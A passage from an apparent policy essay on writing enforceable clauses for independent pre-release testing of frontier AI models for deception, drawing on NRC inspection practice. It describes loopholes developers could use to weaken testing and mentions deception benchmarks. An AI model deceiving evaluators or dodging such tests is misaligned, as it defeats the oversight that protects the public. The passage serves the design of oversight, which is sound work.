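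If a drafter repeated the fifth wording for each of four risks, at 40 hours each, it would use up the whole 160-hour budget from the earlier example and leave no time for benchmarks. A better rule would reserve one block of hours that the evaluator can spend on any severe risk. If benchmarks for the four risks took 20 hours each, 80 hours would remain. The rule could reserve 60 of them for investigation and leave 20 for setting up and writing the report.

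A clause that combined several of the devices might read:

> The evaluator shall run the current deception benchmark, replacing at least a fifth of its questions. It shall spend at least 60 hours investigating the severe risks that concern it most. If it finds signs of deception, the developer shall allow at least ten more working days of testing before release. The evaluator shall publish the hours it spent, the methods it tried and its reasons for omitting any required test.

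This draft still has loopholes. A developer could provide access that barely works, leaving the evaluator to spend most of the 60 hours fixing software faults. The hours should therefore count only once the evaluator has a working setup. To avoid a ten-day delay, a developer could also look for an evaluator that rarely sees "signs of deception". Each extra provision closes one loophole but gives lawyers more to argue about, and a three-page clause might discourage the small organisations that do much of this testing.

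### What a clause needs in order to work

Someone has to pay for the inspection hours, and the NRC charges plants directly for much of its inspectors' time. The plants can't choose their inspectors, just as plants in Gujarat's reformed audits couldn't choose their auditors. Funding doesn't guarantee enough qualified people, though. NRC figures show that seven of its offices at plants fell below 90% of their intended staffing in 2025, which was an improvement on previous years. The shortage of people who can test frontier models is probably worse, so too ambitious a minimum would lead to superficial tests or a long queue.

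Evaluators also need access. US law requires nuclear plants to let NRC inspectors in, and the inspectors stationed there can see what happens between formal inspections. The NRC normally lets them stay at a plant for up to ten years. Rotating them every few months would limit how close they get to the people they inspect, but they would never learn how the plant works. Embedded AI evaluators face the same trade-off, and ten years would be far too long for them because many are already friends with the developers' staff.

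Someone other than the developer has to be able to enforce the duty. If the clause appears only in a contract between the developer and the evaluator, a developer that wants little testing has no reason to enforce it. A regulator could demand the missing hours or refuse to accept the report. The regulator needs supervision too, since the NRC's own Inspector General, not the plants, questioned the agency's completion figures.

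Finally, a decision has to depend on the result, and none did when OpenAI's testers had doubts about GPT-4o. An automatic ban would go too far, as the EPA's reluctance to list air pollutants suggests. The NRC can shut down a plant, but it usually responds to a worrying finding by inspecting more closely. A rule on deception could work the same way. Weak signs would lead to more testing, and confirmed deception in high-stakes work would stop the release until the developer had fixed it and another evaluator had checked the fix.
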